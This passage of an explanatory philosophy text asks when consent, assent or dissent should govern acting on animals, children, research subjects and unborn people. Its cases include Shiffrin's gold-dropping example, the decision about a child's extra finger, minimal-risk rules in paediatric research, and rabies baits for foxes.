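Pepper and Healey argue from the animal's welfare rather than from insult. They think that control over its own life is part of what makes an animal's life go well, apart from any pleasure it brings. Some animals do seem to value doing things for themselves. Rats and pigeons, for example, will often work for food when the same food is freely available beside them. But they may only be gathering information about where food is, and when researchers offered house cats the same choice, most preferred the free food. Even if control is good for Hubert in itself, Dan could take that into account and still find that a night indoors was worth more. To show that Hubert has a right to control, and not only an interest in it, Pepper and Healey need the further claim that others may not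 weigh his control against other goods in this way, which was also the point in dispute about Nadia.

Their example has another weakness. They say Hubert is competent to stay outside because he understands the risks, which include cars, raccoons and frostbite. He has probably learned to avoid cars, but he is much less likely to know what a night at minus 25 will do to his ears, and Dan can't explain frostbite to him any more than he can explain a virus. If ignorance of the virus makes Hubert incompetent to refuse a vaccine, ignorance of frostbite should make him incompetent to stay out on the coldest nights. The argument is stronger for choices with few hidden consequences, such as whether to be stroked, to play or to sit on someone's lap. Animals know nearly everything that matters to those choices, and the two views will almost always lead to the same decision.

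The requirement of a real chance to refuse may also apply more widely than the examples suggest. A dog that can refuse a walk still cannot refuse to live with its owner, who decides what it eats, when it goes out and whether it has puppies. In *Pets, Power and Legitimacy* (2025), Healey and Pepper argue that this power is illegitimate even when owners are kind, and that people have strong reason to stop keeping pets altogether. A reader who doubts that conclusion can still accept the narrower claim that a dog's refusal counts when the dog knows what it is refusing.

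### When research subjects want to stop

In the United States, researchers who want to include a child in a medical study usually need a parent's permission and also the child's assent if the child is capable of giving it. The rules define assent as active agreement, so a child who merely fails to object has not assented. But an ethics board can let researchers go ahead without assent if the study offers the child an important health benefit available only through the research.

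The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known international statement of research ethics, holds that doctors should respect the dissent of potential subjects who cannot give consent. The European Union's 2001 directive on drug trials required investigators to *consider* a child's explicit wish to refuse or leave a trial, if the child could form an opinion. The 2014 regulation that replaced it requires them to *respect* that wish.

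These rules combine two reasons for stopping. An 11-year-old who says she has had enough blood tests has made a decision about her own body, even if the law doesn't treat her decision as fully competent. Noor cannot make any decision about a study. If a researcher wants a blood sample and Noor screams and will not settle, he should stop because she is suffering with no benefit to herself. For such research, David Wendler and Seema Shah proposed in 2003 requiring assent only from about age 14 but respecting the dissent of children of any age. Their proposal makes sense if it is much easier to show that one wants a study to stop than to understand the study.

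The American exception for beneficial research also makes sense on the evidence view. If a trial drug is a sick child's best hope, her dislike of the needle is weak evidence that the trial is bad for her overall, because she may be overlooking the benefit. The same dislike is strong evidence that taking part is against her interests when the study does nothing for her.

Animal research almost never benefits the animals in it. By the same reasoning, their dissent should count for a great deal, yet the usual rules require researchers to reduce pain and distress but don't give animals any way to leave. Chimpanzees were a partial exception. In 2011 a committee of the American Institute of Medicine proposed that behavioural studies should use only "acquiescent" chimpanzees. An acquiescent chimpanzee might, for example, come to the front of its enclosure and hold out an arm instead of being caught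 and sedated.

In *Is There a Role for Assent or Dissent in Animal Research?* (2015), Holly Kantin and David Wendler argued that researchers should take account of any animal's dissent because it indicates harm. They argued that dissent also matters for a second reason in chimpanzees, at least, because chimpanzees are agents with an interest in what they do. The philosopher Andrew Fenton had argued a year earlier that a chimpanzee's sustained dissent should be enough to exclude it from harmful research. Both proposals allow for an animal shying away from a new machine one day and walking happily into it the next.

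Some experiments already let animals refuse to take part. The neuroscientist Gregory Berns trained pet dogs to lie still in a brain scanner without straps or sedation. He modelled the rules on research with children, so the owners signed consent forms and the dogs could leave at any time. A dog that has practised in a model scanner and gets a treat afterwards understands most of what matters to it about the scan.

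That is much harder to claim when the harm comes later. A monkey may hold out its arm for an injection because it wants a grape, but if the syringe contains a virus, the monkey has assented at most to the needle. Researchers also sometimes limit how much monkeys drink so that they will work for juice. On Pepper and Healey's account, this would invalidate the monkeys' assent, because the researchers deprived them to get it. Pepper and Healey do not apply their account to laboratory animals, because they think confining animals for experiments already violates the animals' rights.

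Kantin and Wendler's proposal is more useful to a laboratory that will keep its animals anyway. The laboratory could give a macaque a way to leave a memory test and learn from how often the macaque uses it. If the macaque leaves every session after the first hour, the sessions are probably too long, and the researchers can shorten them. But a rat in a poisoning experiment would leave as soon as it felt ill, so researchers could not let it withdraw and still finish the experiment.

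## Deciding whether to act without consent

Researchers who poison rats know that the rats would leave if they could, and they go ahead for the sake of others. A dentist who pulls a toddler's infected milk tooth may also have to ignore a struggling patient, but few people object. She is preventing pain and a worse infection, waiting would be dangerous, and another tooth will grow in the gap. She also knows what untreated infections do, and we can suppose she gains nothing from pulling it. Each of these facts makes it easier to justify acting without consent.

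People agree more about which serious harms they want to avoid, such as an abscess, than about which benefits they want. Someone who acts without consent is therefore less likely to misjudge the person's interests when preventing a serious harm than when providing an extra benefit. If the dentist could safely wait until the child was old enough to answer, pulling the tooth now would mean acting without the good evidence his answer would give about his interests. On the authority view, it would also take away a decision that was going to be his. A reversible mistake does less harm and leaves him something to decide later.

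Asking someone whether they want a procedure is more useful when its benefit to them is uncertain, so uncertainty is a reason to wait if they will ever be able to answer. It is also a reason to distrust optimistic estimates of the benefit. Parents are most likely to go ahead with an operation on their child when somebody has told them it will do a lot of good, and some of the people who say so have overestimated the benefit.

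A person's judgment about what is good for someone else is weaker evidence when the person stands to gain from the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operation is as likely to be good for a child as bad. A surgeon on a salary recommends it in 80 per cent of the good cases and 20 per cent of the bad ones, so her recommendation raises the probability that it is good from 0.5 to 0.8. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation recommends it in 90 per cent of the good cases and 60 per cent of the bad ones, so his recommendation raises the probability only to 0.6. This can happen without any dishonesty if he finds the case for operating a little more convincing than it is.

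### Gold from the sky

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin (1999) thinks the difference between preventing harm and adding a benefit matters for a deeper reason than how often people misjudge it. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, she accepts that a rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save him from something worse. But the rescuer may not break it to give him a *pure benefit*, meaning a benefit other than the removal or prevention of harm. Her examples include twenty extra IQ points and a supernormal memory.

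Shiffrin imagines a rich man, Wealthy, who wants to share his money with the people of a nearby island. They do not need it, and he can give it to them only by dropping cubes of gold from his plane. He takes care not to hit anyone. Most of the islanders are surprised and pleased, but one cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. Unlucky may be better off overall, since the gold is worth far more to him than the use of his arm for six weeks. Shiffrin still thinks Wealthy lacked adequate justification for putting him at risk.

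A simple welfare calculation would favour dropping the gold. Suppose there are 100 islanders, each cube adds 10 units of welfare for whoever gets it, and a broken arm reduces welfare by 30. Before the plane takes off, each islander can expect to gain 10 and has a 1 per cent chance of losing 30, an expected net gain of 9.7. If Wealthy cannot ask them, someone who cares only about their interests should tell him to go ahead.

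Shiffrin's objection depends on her account of harm. On the usual comparative account, an event harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been, so a man who gains a fortune and a broken arm may not have been harmed. Shiffrin counts broken bones, pain, disability and death as harms even when benefits come with them. She thinks they make a person endure his life rather than run it, which opens a gap between his life and his will. Choosing to bear the harm partly or wholly closes that gap. Unlucky could therefore reasonably accept a broken arm in exchange for the gold, but Wealthy could not accept it on his behalf.

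The rule against harming someone without consent to give them a pure benefit needs some limits. Parents make a teenager stay in and study so that he can go to a better university. The studying is unpleasant for him, and the better university looks like a pure benefit. Singh, in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, restricts the rule to harms that are more than trivial, so it doesn't forbid what the parents do. He also thinks that defenders of paternalism mostly rely on cases where paternalism averts a greater harm, so they agree with Shiffrin more than they seem to.

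It is also unclear which benefits are pure. Teaching a reluctant child to read may give her a pure benefit, or it may save her from the harm of illiteracy. Shiffrin can count illiteracy as a harm, but then the rule depends on how much else counts as one. The clearest cases are those where everyone would be all right without the benefit, as the islanders were.

### Having children

Joel Feinberg compared having a child whose life will contain serious hardship with breaking a man's leg while saving his life. He thought that in both cases a bad thing is justified because a greater good depends on it. Shiffrin replied that the man was in danger, and a child who does not yet exist is not. Everyone suffers pain and loss, and dies. Parents expose their child to all this without her consent, and they cannot say they are saving her from something worse. Having children therefore looks more like Shiffrin's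 example of dropping gold on people, which enriches them but can injure them, than like rescuing someone.

Shiffrin's view is weaker than *anti-natalism*, the view that having children is always or nearly always wrong. She thinks that having a child is morally problematic, and wrong unless the parents commit themselves to sharing or easing the burdens the child will face. Singh doubts that this commitment helps. Planning to pay Unlucky's hospital bills would have been decent of Wealthy, but it would not have given him permission to drop the gold.

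In *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, Magnusson (2026) contends that several other replies to the argument are all weaker than they first appear. One is that parents can consent for the child. Pruss (2026), in *Antinatalism and proxy consent*, points out that doctors accept parents' consent when a child is too young to give it. But parents have this power so that they can look after the child's interests. They could not validly consent to someone breaking their healthy daughter's arm for a bag of gold, so an anti-natalist can say that they cannot consent to the harms of life for her either. They also badly want the child, which makes them less reliable judges of whether it is good for her to exist.

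Another reply is that the child would consent if anyone could ask her, since most people are glad to be alive. According to Singh, hypothetical consent justifies harming someone to prevent a greater harm, but not to give them a pure benefit. The child also has no values yet for her parents to consult. Doctors who wonder whether an unconscious woman would accept surgery can look in her bag for a card stating her wishes, but a couple deciding whether to conceive can only guess what most people would say.

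David DeGrazia, who rejects the argument, distinguishes imposing a harm from exposing someone to it. He argues that parents usually only expose their children to harms such as broken arms, by bringing them into a world that also offers great benefits. Singh answers that the child has not agreed to the exposure either. Wealthy's case partly supports Singh, because Wealthy exposed 100 people to a risk without meaning to hit anyone.

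A more basic objection is that existence may not be a benefit at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) notes that being conceived does not make a child better off than she would otherwise have been, because she would not otherwise have existed. Shiffrin can reply that harms and benefits don't need this comparison, and that a toothache is bad for a child even if she could not have existed without teeth. The entry also objects that the argument may prove too much. If every life contains harm, and nobody may impose harm for a pure benefit, then nobody may have a child. Many readers will take that as a sign that the rule is flawed.

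Missing consent seems to matter less in conceiving a child than it did on the island. Wealthy's neighbours existed, had views about falling gold, and lost the chance to express them. A child who has not been conceived has no views, so her silence is not evidence about her interests, and conceiving her does not override or pre-empt any decision of hers. Shiffrin's best answer is the unconscious man. He can't express a view either, yet the rescuer still may not break his arm to improve his memory. But he already has a body and a life to control, and he would have kept both if the rescuer had left him alone. The rule is persuasive as a protection for people like him, but it is much less clear that it extends to someone who will have neither a body nor a life unless her parents act.

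### Whether to wait for the child to decide

Theo is two and has a sixth finger on his left hand. It works and does not hurt him. A surgeon could remove it, but the removal would be permanent. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that losing the finger would benefit Theo by 10 units, because other children would leave him alone and gloves would fit. Suppose there is also a 0.4 probability that it would harm him by 10 units, because he would have found the finger useful or the scar would ache.

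act now = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If his parents wait until he is 18, he can decide for himself. Suppose he will then agree to the operation in 90 per cent of the cases where it would be good for him and 30 per cent of the cases where it would be bad. By then he will have gone through school with the finger, so suppose also that the delay cuts the possible gain from 10 to 8.

wait = 0.6 × 0.9 × 8 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 4.32 − 1.2 = 3.12

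So it is better to wait. Theo loses something by having the operation late, and he will turn down one in ten of the operations that would have been good for him. But he will also turn down 70 per cent of those that would have been bad for him, which outweighs both losses. Acting now would be better only if the delay cut the gain below about 5.9, because 0.54 × 5.9 − 1.2 is roughly 2.

The answer also depends on how confident his parents can be today.

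| Probability that the operation is good for Theo | Act now | Wait until he can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 5.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 6.7 |

Operating and waiting are equally good at a probability of about 0.71. If Theo's parents rely on the surgeon who earns a fee for each operation, the probability is 0.6 and they should wait. If the salaried surgeon also recommends the operation and they rely on her judgement instead, the probability is 0.8 and they should go ahead.

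Now suppose, unrealistically, that a surgeon could store the finger and reattach it. If Theo's parents have it removed now and he disagrees at 18, he can have it back. Assume he has then lost 2 units if the removal was bad for him and nothing if it was good. With the same pattern of answers, acting now is worth 0.54 × 10 − 0.28 × 2 − 0.12 × 10, or 3.64, which is more than waiting. Waiting was valuable because it let Theo decide when he was better informed, and a reversible operation would also let him do that, without making him wait.

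Many dogs have a dewclaw, a small extra digit on the inside of the leg, which sometimes catches on things and tears. Suppose a vet is deciding whether to remove one, with the same odds, gains and losses as in Theo's case. The dog will never be able to say whether it wants the operation, so waiting is worth only 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 10, or 0.8, compared with 2 for acting now. The owner might still learn something by waiting, such as whether the claw keeps tearing. If watching the dog for a year predicted its interests as well as Theo's answer would predict his, waiting would be as good for the dog as for Theo. But the owner needs a reason of this kind to wait, since the dog's future consent can't be one.

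Theo's answer at 18 may also depend on what his parents did. He may become fond of the finger if he grows up with it, or be glad to look like everyone else if he doesn't. Since he could sincerely approve of either choice, his parents should doubt that getting it right is 20 units better than getting it wrong.

### The right to an open future

Feinberg's argument gives a different reason for Theo's parents to wait. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), he argued that children hold some adult rights in trust, which they cannot use yet but other people can already violate. A two-month-old baby cannot walk, but someone who cut off her legs would violate her right to walk where she likes. Similarly, Theo cannot yet decide what surgeons do to his hand, and anyone who removes the finger now makes that decision for him permanently.

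Parents cannot keep every option open. A girl who starts the violin at four will probably never be an Olympic gymnast, and if she takes up neither, she will probably not excel at either. Parents also have to bring a child up with some language and some values, which will shape what she later wants. The right is therefore easier to apply to operations than to upbringing, because a surgeon can usually refrain from operating on a child, but whoever raises her will shape her mind.

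Feldman (2021) argues in *Vaccination and the Child's Right to an Open Future* that this right may require adults to vaccinate a child rather than wait until the child can consent. A boy paralysed by polio has fewer options at 18 than a boy vaccinated without his consent. Vaccination also prevents a harm that may well come before he is old enough to choose.

Feinberg's idea has been central to arguments about genital surgery on children who do not need it for their health. In 2019 the Brussels Collaboration on Bodily Integrity, a group of doctors, lawyers and ethicists, proposed a strict test of medical necessity. The child's body must be in a state that poses a serious and urgent threat to her well-being, and surgery must be the least harmful practical way to remove that threat. They argued that otherwise surgeons should wait until she can decide. This test combines three of the considerations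 that made the dentist's case easy, and surgery on Theo's finger would not meet it.

The case for waiting is strongest for operations on intersex children, whose sex characteristics do not fit the usual definitions of male or female. Surgeons used to make these children's genitals look more typical in infancy, hoping to spare them shame and confusion. But the surgery is irreversible and can reduce sexual sensation, and a baby cannot say whether she will live as a woman. Doctors who wait can learn things that no test on the infant could have shown. In 2015 Malta banned surgery on a minor's sex characteristics if it can wait until the person is able to consent, with narrow exceptions.

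Doctors disagree more about circumcising healthy boys. The Royal Dutch Medical Association concluded in 2010 that it conflicts with a boy's right to autonomy and physical integrity. Two years later, the American Academy of Pediatrics concluded that its health benefits outweigh its risks, though not by enough to recommend it for every newborn, and that parents should decide. In Theo's calculation, much of the disagreement is about how much smaller the gain is if parents wait. Circumcision makes urinary infections less common in infancy, and a boy circumcised later misses that benefit. It can also make him less likely to catch HIV from sex with women, but he could get nearly all of this benefit if he chose to be circumcised at 16. Jewish parents traditionally have their sons circumcised on the eighth day, and for them waiting may also leave the boy outside a community he would have been glad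 to belong to. But they have their own reasons for wanting him in it, so they may overestimate how glad he would be.

Even if waiting would be slightly better for a child, it does not follow that the state should make parents wait. Diekema argues in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* that the state should override parents who refuse treatment for a child to prevent harm, not merely because another choice would be better for the child. Parents make hundreds of choices that are not quite the best for their children, and officials who corrected them all would do more damage than the parents. If the same threshold applies to operations that parents request, critics of circumcision have to show that it seriously harms boys before the state could justifiably intervene. A difference of 1.1 units would still be enough to advise Theo's parents against surgery.

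### A ceiling on risk in research

Regulators allow some research on children who cannot validly consent and will not benefit, but they cap the risk. A healthy child who gives blood for a study of kidney disease, for example, gets nothing from it and may have to put up with a needle for the sake of the research. The considerations above make this hard to justify. But the National Academies' *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) points out that hardly any study is entirely free of risk, so a rule against all risk would block much of the research that makes medicine safer for children.

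In the United States, an ethics board may approve government-funded research that offers a child no benefit if the risk is "minimal". Resnik explains in *Making Sense of the Undue Burden Interpretation of Minimal Risk* that this means no greater than the risks people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical and psychological examinations. A board may also approve a minor increase over minimal risk, but only if the study is likely to produce vital knowledge about a condition the child has. Anything riskier needs approval from the federal government. The international guidelines that Rid, Emanuel and Wendler quote mention only routine examinations, which may set a much lower limit, since a check-up is safer than many things children do after school.

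Ethics boards have applied the American definition of minimal risk very unevenly. In results published in 2004, 23 per cent of their chairs rated an allergy skin test as minimal risk, 43 per cent as a minor increase over minimal risk, and 27 per cent as riskier than that.

The following year, David Wendler and colleagues estimated the risks children face in daily life. They calculated that an average car trip kills about 0.06 per million children aged 14 or under and 0.4 per million aged 15 to 19. Sport was more likely to injure them, with about 1,900 injuries, including 180 broken bones, per million games of basketball. That is about one broken bone every 5,600 games, and most parents would be appalled by a study that broke bones as often. Wendler and colleagues concluded that boards were too cautious about some procedures, but that the standard might not protect children enough from other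 procedures.

Five years later, Rid and colleagues proposed a way to make such comparisons systematically. A board would list every possible harm, rate each on a seven-step scale from negligible to catastrophic, and estimate its likelihood. It would then compare each likelihood with that of an equally bad harm from a familiar activity. This stops a board from treating a small chance of death as equivalent to a large chance of a bruise, but the method includes no rule for choosing the familiar activity.

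In *On the Minimal Risk Threshold in Research With Children*, Binik proposes that the standard for minimal risk should be the daily lives of children whom daily life does not unduly burden. She rejects using the daily life of the child in the study, since researchers could then expose children in a violent neighbourhood to greater risks than children in a safe one, simply because their lives are already worse. She also rejects the common alternative of using the daily lives of healthy children.

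Children play basketball because they enjoy it, and they get something from most car trips. The study offers this child nothing, so the fact that she already takes similar risks does not justify adding another. It shows at most that parents need not worry about the risk. The justification has to come from the good the research does for other children, and the ceiling limits how much risk anyone may impose on her to achieve it.

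The rules for emergency research have no such fixed ceiling. Researchers have to test treatments for cardiac arrest on people who are unconscious and will die within minutes. Since 1996 American regulators have allowed this without consent if the condition is life-threatening, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, there is no time to get consent, and the patient might benefit. Researchers must use whatever time there is to contact the family. They also have to consult the local community beforehand and announce the trial publicly. In one trial of a blood substitute, people could opt out by wearing a blue bracelet, but unconscious patients without one had most likely never heard of the trial.

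Hypothetical consent is less helpful for deciding whether to enroll someone in a trial than for deciding whether to perform ordinary emergency surgery. Nearly everyone wants to live, but people disagree about joining trials, as the emergency patients in Michigan did.

One argument for trials that enrol patients without consent is that doctors who avoid them may be badly wrong about what is good for their patients. For decades, many doctors gave steroids to people with serious head injuries to reduce brain swelling. The CRASH trial (2004) assigned 10,008 adults with head injuries to a steroid or a placebo, and some hospitals enrolled unconscious patients without anyone's consent. Within two weeks, 21.1 per cent of the steroid group had died, compared with 17.9 per cent of the placebo group. Doctors who had prescribed steroids outside a trial had not asked their unconscious patients either,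 and they had been causing roughly one extra death for every 31 people they treated.

### Vaccinating wild foxes

Since 1978, European governments have scattered baits containing rabies vaccine for foxes to eat, and they have largely rid western and central Europe of fox rabies. They did this to protect people and livestock. But *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications* (Sandler and Palmer, 2025) lists vaccination, fertility control and help in bad weather among the more modest ways to improve wild animals' own lives.

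Most considerations favour the baits. Rabies kills almost every fox that develops symptoms, often after days of confusion and paralysis, so the vaccine prevents a severe harm. Foxes will never be able to decide about vaccination, so waiting would only allow time for research while more foxes die. Vaccination cannot be reversed in an individual fox, but if a government stops dropping baits, most of the foxes will be young and unvaccinated within a few years.

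The method also matters. A fox that eats a vaccine bait has shown only that it likes the taste, so it has not assented to being vaccinated. But a fox that doesn't want the bait can leave it, whereas catching and injecting each fox would mean ignoring its terror and perhaps injuring it.

Sebo writes in *Wild animal ethics* that people who do not judge acts only by their consequences tend to think we should leave wild animals alone out of respect for their autonomy. That is a good reason not to move foxes to a sanctuary just because they might be happier there. It is a weaker objection to vaccine baits, because a fox with rabies soon loses control of its own body. Sandler and Palmer note that a duty not to harm wild animals does not by itself imply a duty to help them. Someone may think that trapping a fox wrongs it and still not believe that people owe it a vaccine.

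The greatest difficulty is uncertainty about the effects on other animals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that baits in one district save 80 foxes from rabies and spare each of them 10 units of suffering, a gain of 800. Each fox then eats 2,000 voles that would otherwise have died some other way. If being eaten by a fox is worse for a vole than dying the other way by just 0.005 units, the 160,000 voles lose 800 units and the gain disappears. If it is better by the same amount, because it is quicker than starving, the gain doubles. Nobody can measure a vole's suffering to within 0.005 units. Sebo adds that an animal saved from one death may later suffer a worse one, and that our ignorance grows when we try to save many animals at once.

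Katz (2025), in *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management*, thinks such uncertainty is not enough to justify doing nothing, because the suffering in nature is severe and continues while people deliberate. He still argues for caution, because a change to an ecosystem may be irreversible and would then prevent people who know more from doing better later. This supports measures whose risks are low relative to their expected benefits. Vaccination seems a much better candidate than some of the long-term proposals Sandler and Palmer describe, such as engineering predators so that they no longer hunt.

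If vaccination led to more foxes than the land could feed, a manager might consider adding contraceptives. These are harder to justify than vaccination because a treated vixen may lose her chance to have cubs mainly so that other foxes have enough to eat. Her position is more like that of a child in research than that of a child being vaccinated. Sebo also warns that giving contraceptives to carnivores could cause changes down the food chain that are very hard to predict.

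Governments vaccinated foxes against rabies to protect people, and this happened to be good for the foxes too. Their bias toward people is clearer with other diseases, since they rarely scatter vaccines against those that kill foxes but threaten nobody else.

### Where the authority and evidence views disagree

The two views usually lead to the same choice for a fox or a newborn, because a being that can't make a competent decision gives us none to respect, and we have only our estimate of its interests to go on. The views can lead to different choices when the being can decide for itself or will one day be able to.

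Suppose the delay would cut the gain from Theo's operation to 4 units. Waiting would then be worth only about 1 unit, so on the evidence view his parents should have the finger removed now. An authority theorist who accepts Feinberg's rights in trust would probably tell them to wait anyway, because Theo can live with the finger and the decision will be his. But if the finger caused him constant pain, it would be cruel to make him bear it for sixteen years so that he could choose to end it. So she also needs to say how much harm justifies acting early, and she can use Shiffrin's rule to set that threshold.

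The two views disagree more sharply if Theo's parents expect him to choose badly. Suppose that at 18 he will agree to the operation half the time, whether or not it is good for him. With the original gain of 8, waiting is worth 0.3 × 8 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4, while acting now is worth 2. On the evidence view, his expected bad judgement is a reason to operate before he can refuse. On the authority view, operating early for that reason is worse, because his parents would be preventing him from making a decision that belongs to him.

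Evidence theorists and authority theorists also disagree about Wealthy's flight. An evidence theorist has to approve of it if the gold is valuable enough and the islanders really can't answer. An authority theorist can say that the islanders' bodies are not Wealthy's to risk, however good the odds.

In research, the authority view permits more than the evidence view. A competent adult can agree to let researchers infect her with malaria, and on the authority view her agreement is a good reason to let them, since the risk is hers to take. An evidence theorist must either show that taking part is good for her, perhaps because she cares about ending malaria, or argue that the benefit to other people justifies it. But if the benefit to others is enough, it is hard to explain why researchers need her consent and may not use someone who cannot give it. The usual rules let adults volunteer for risks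 that no parent may accept for a child, which is easier to explain if consent is more than evidence of what is good for the person who gives it.
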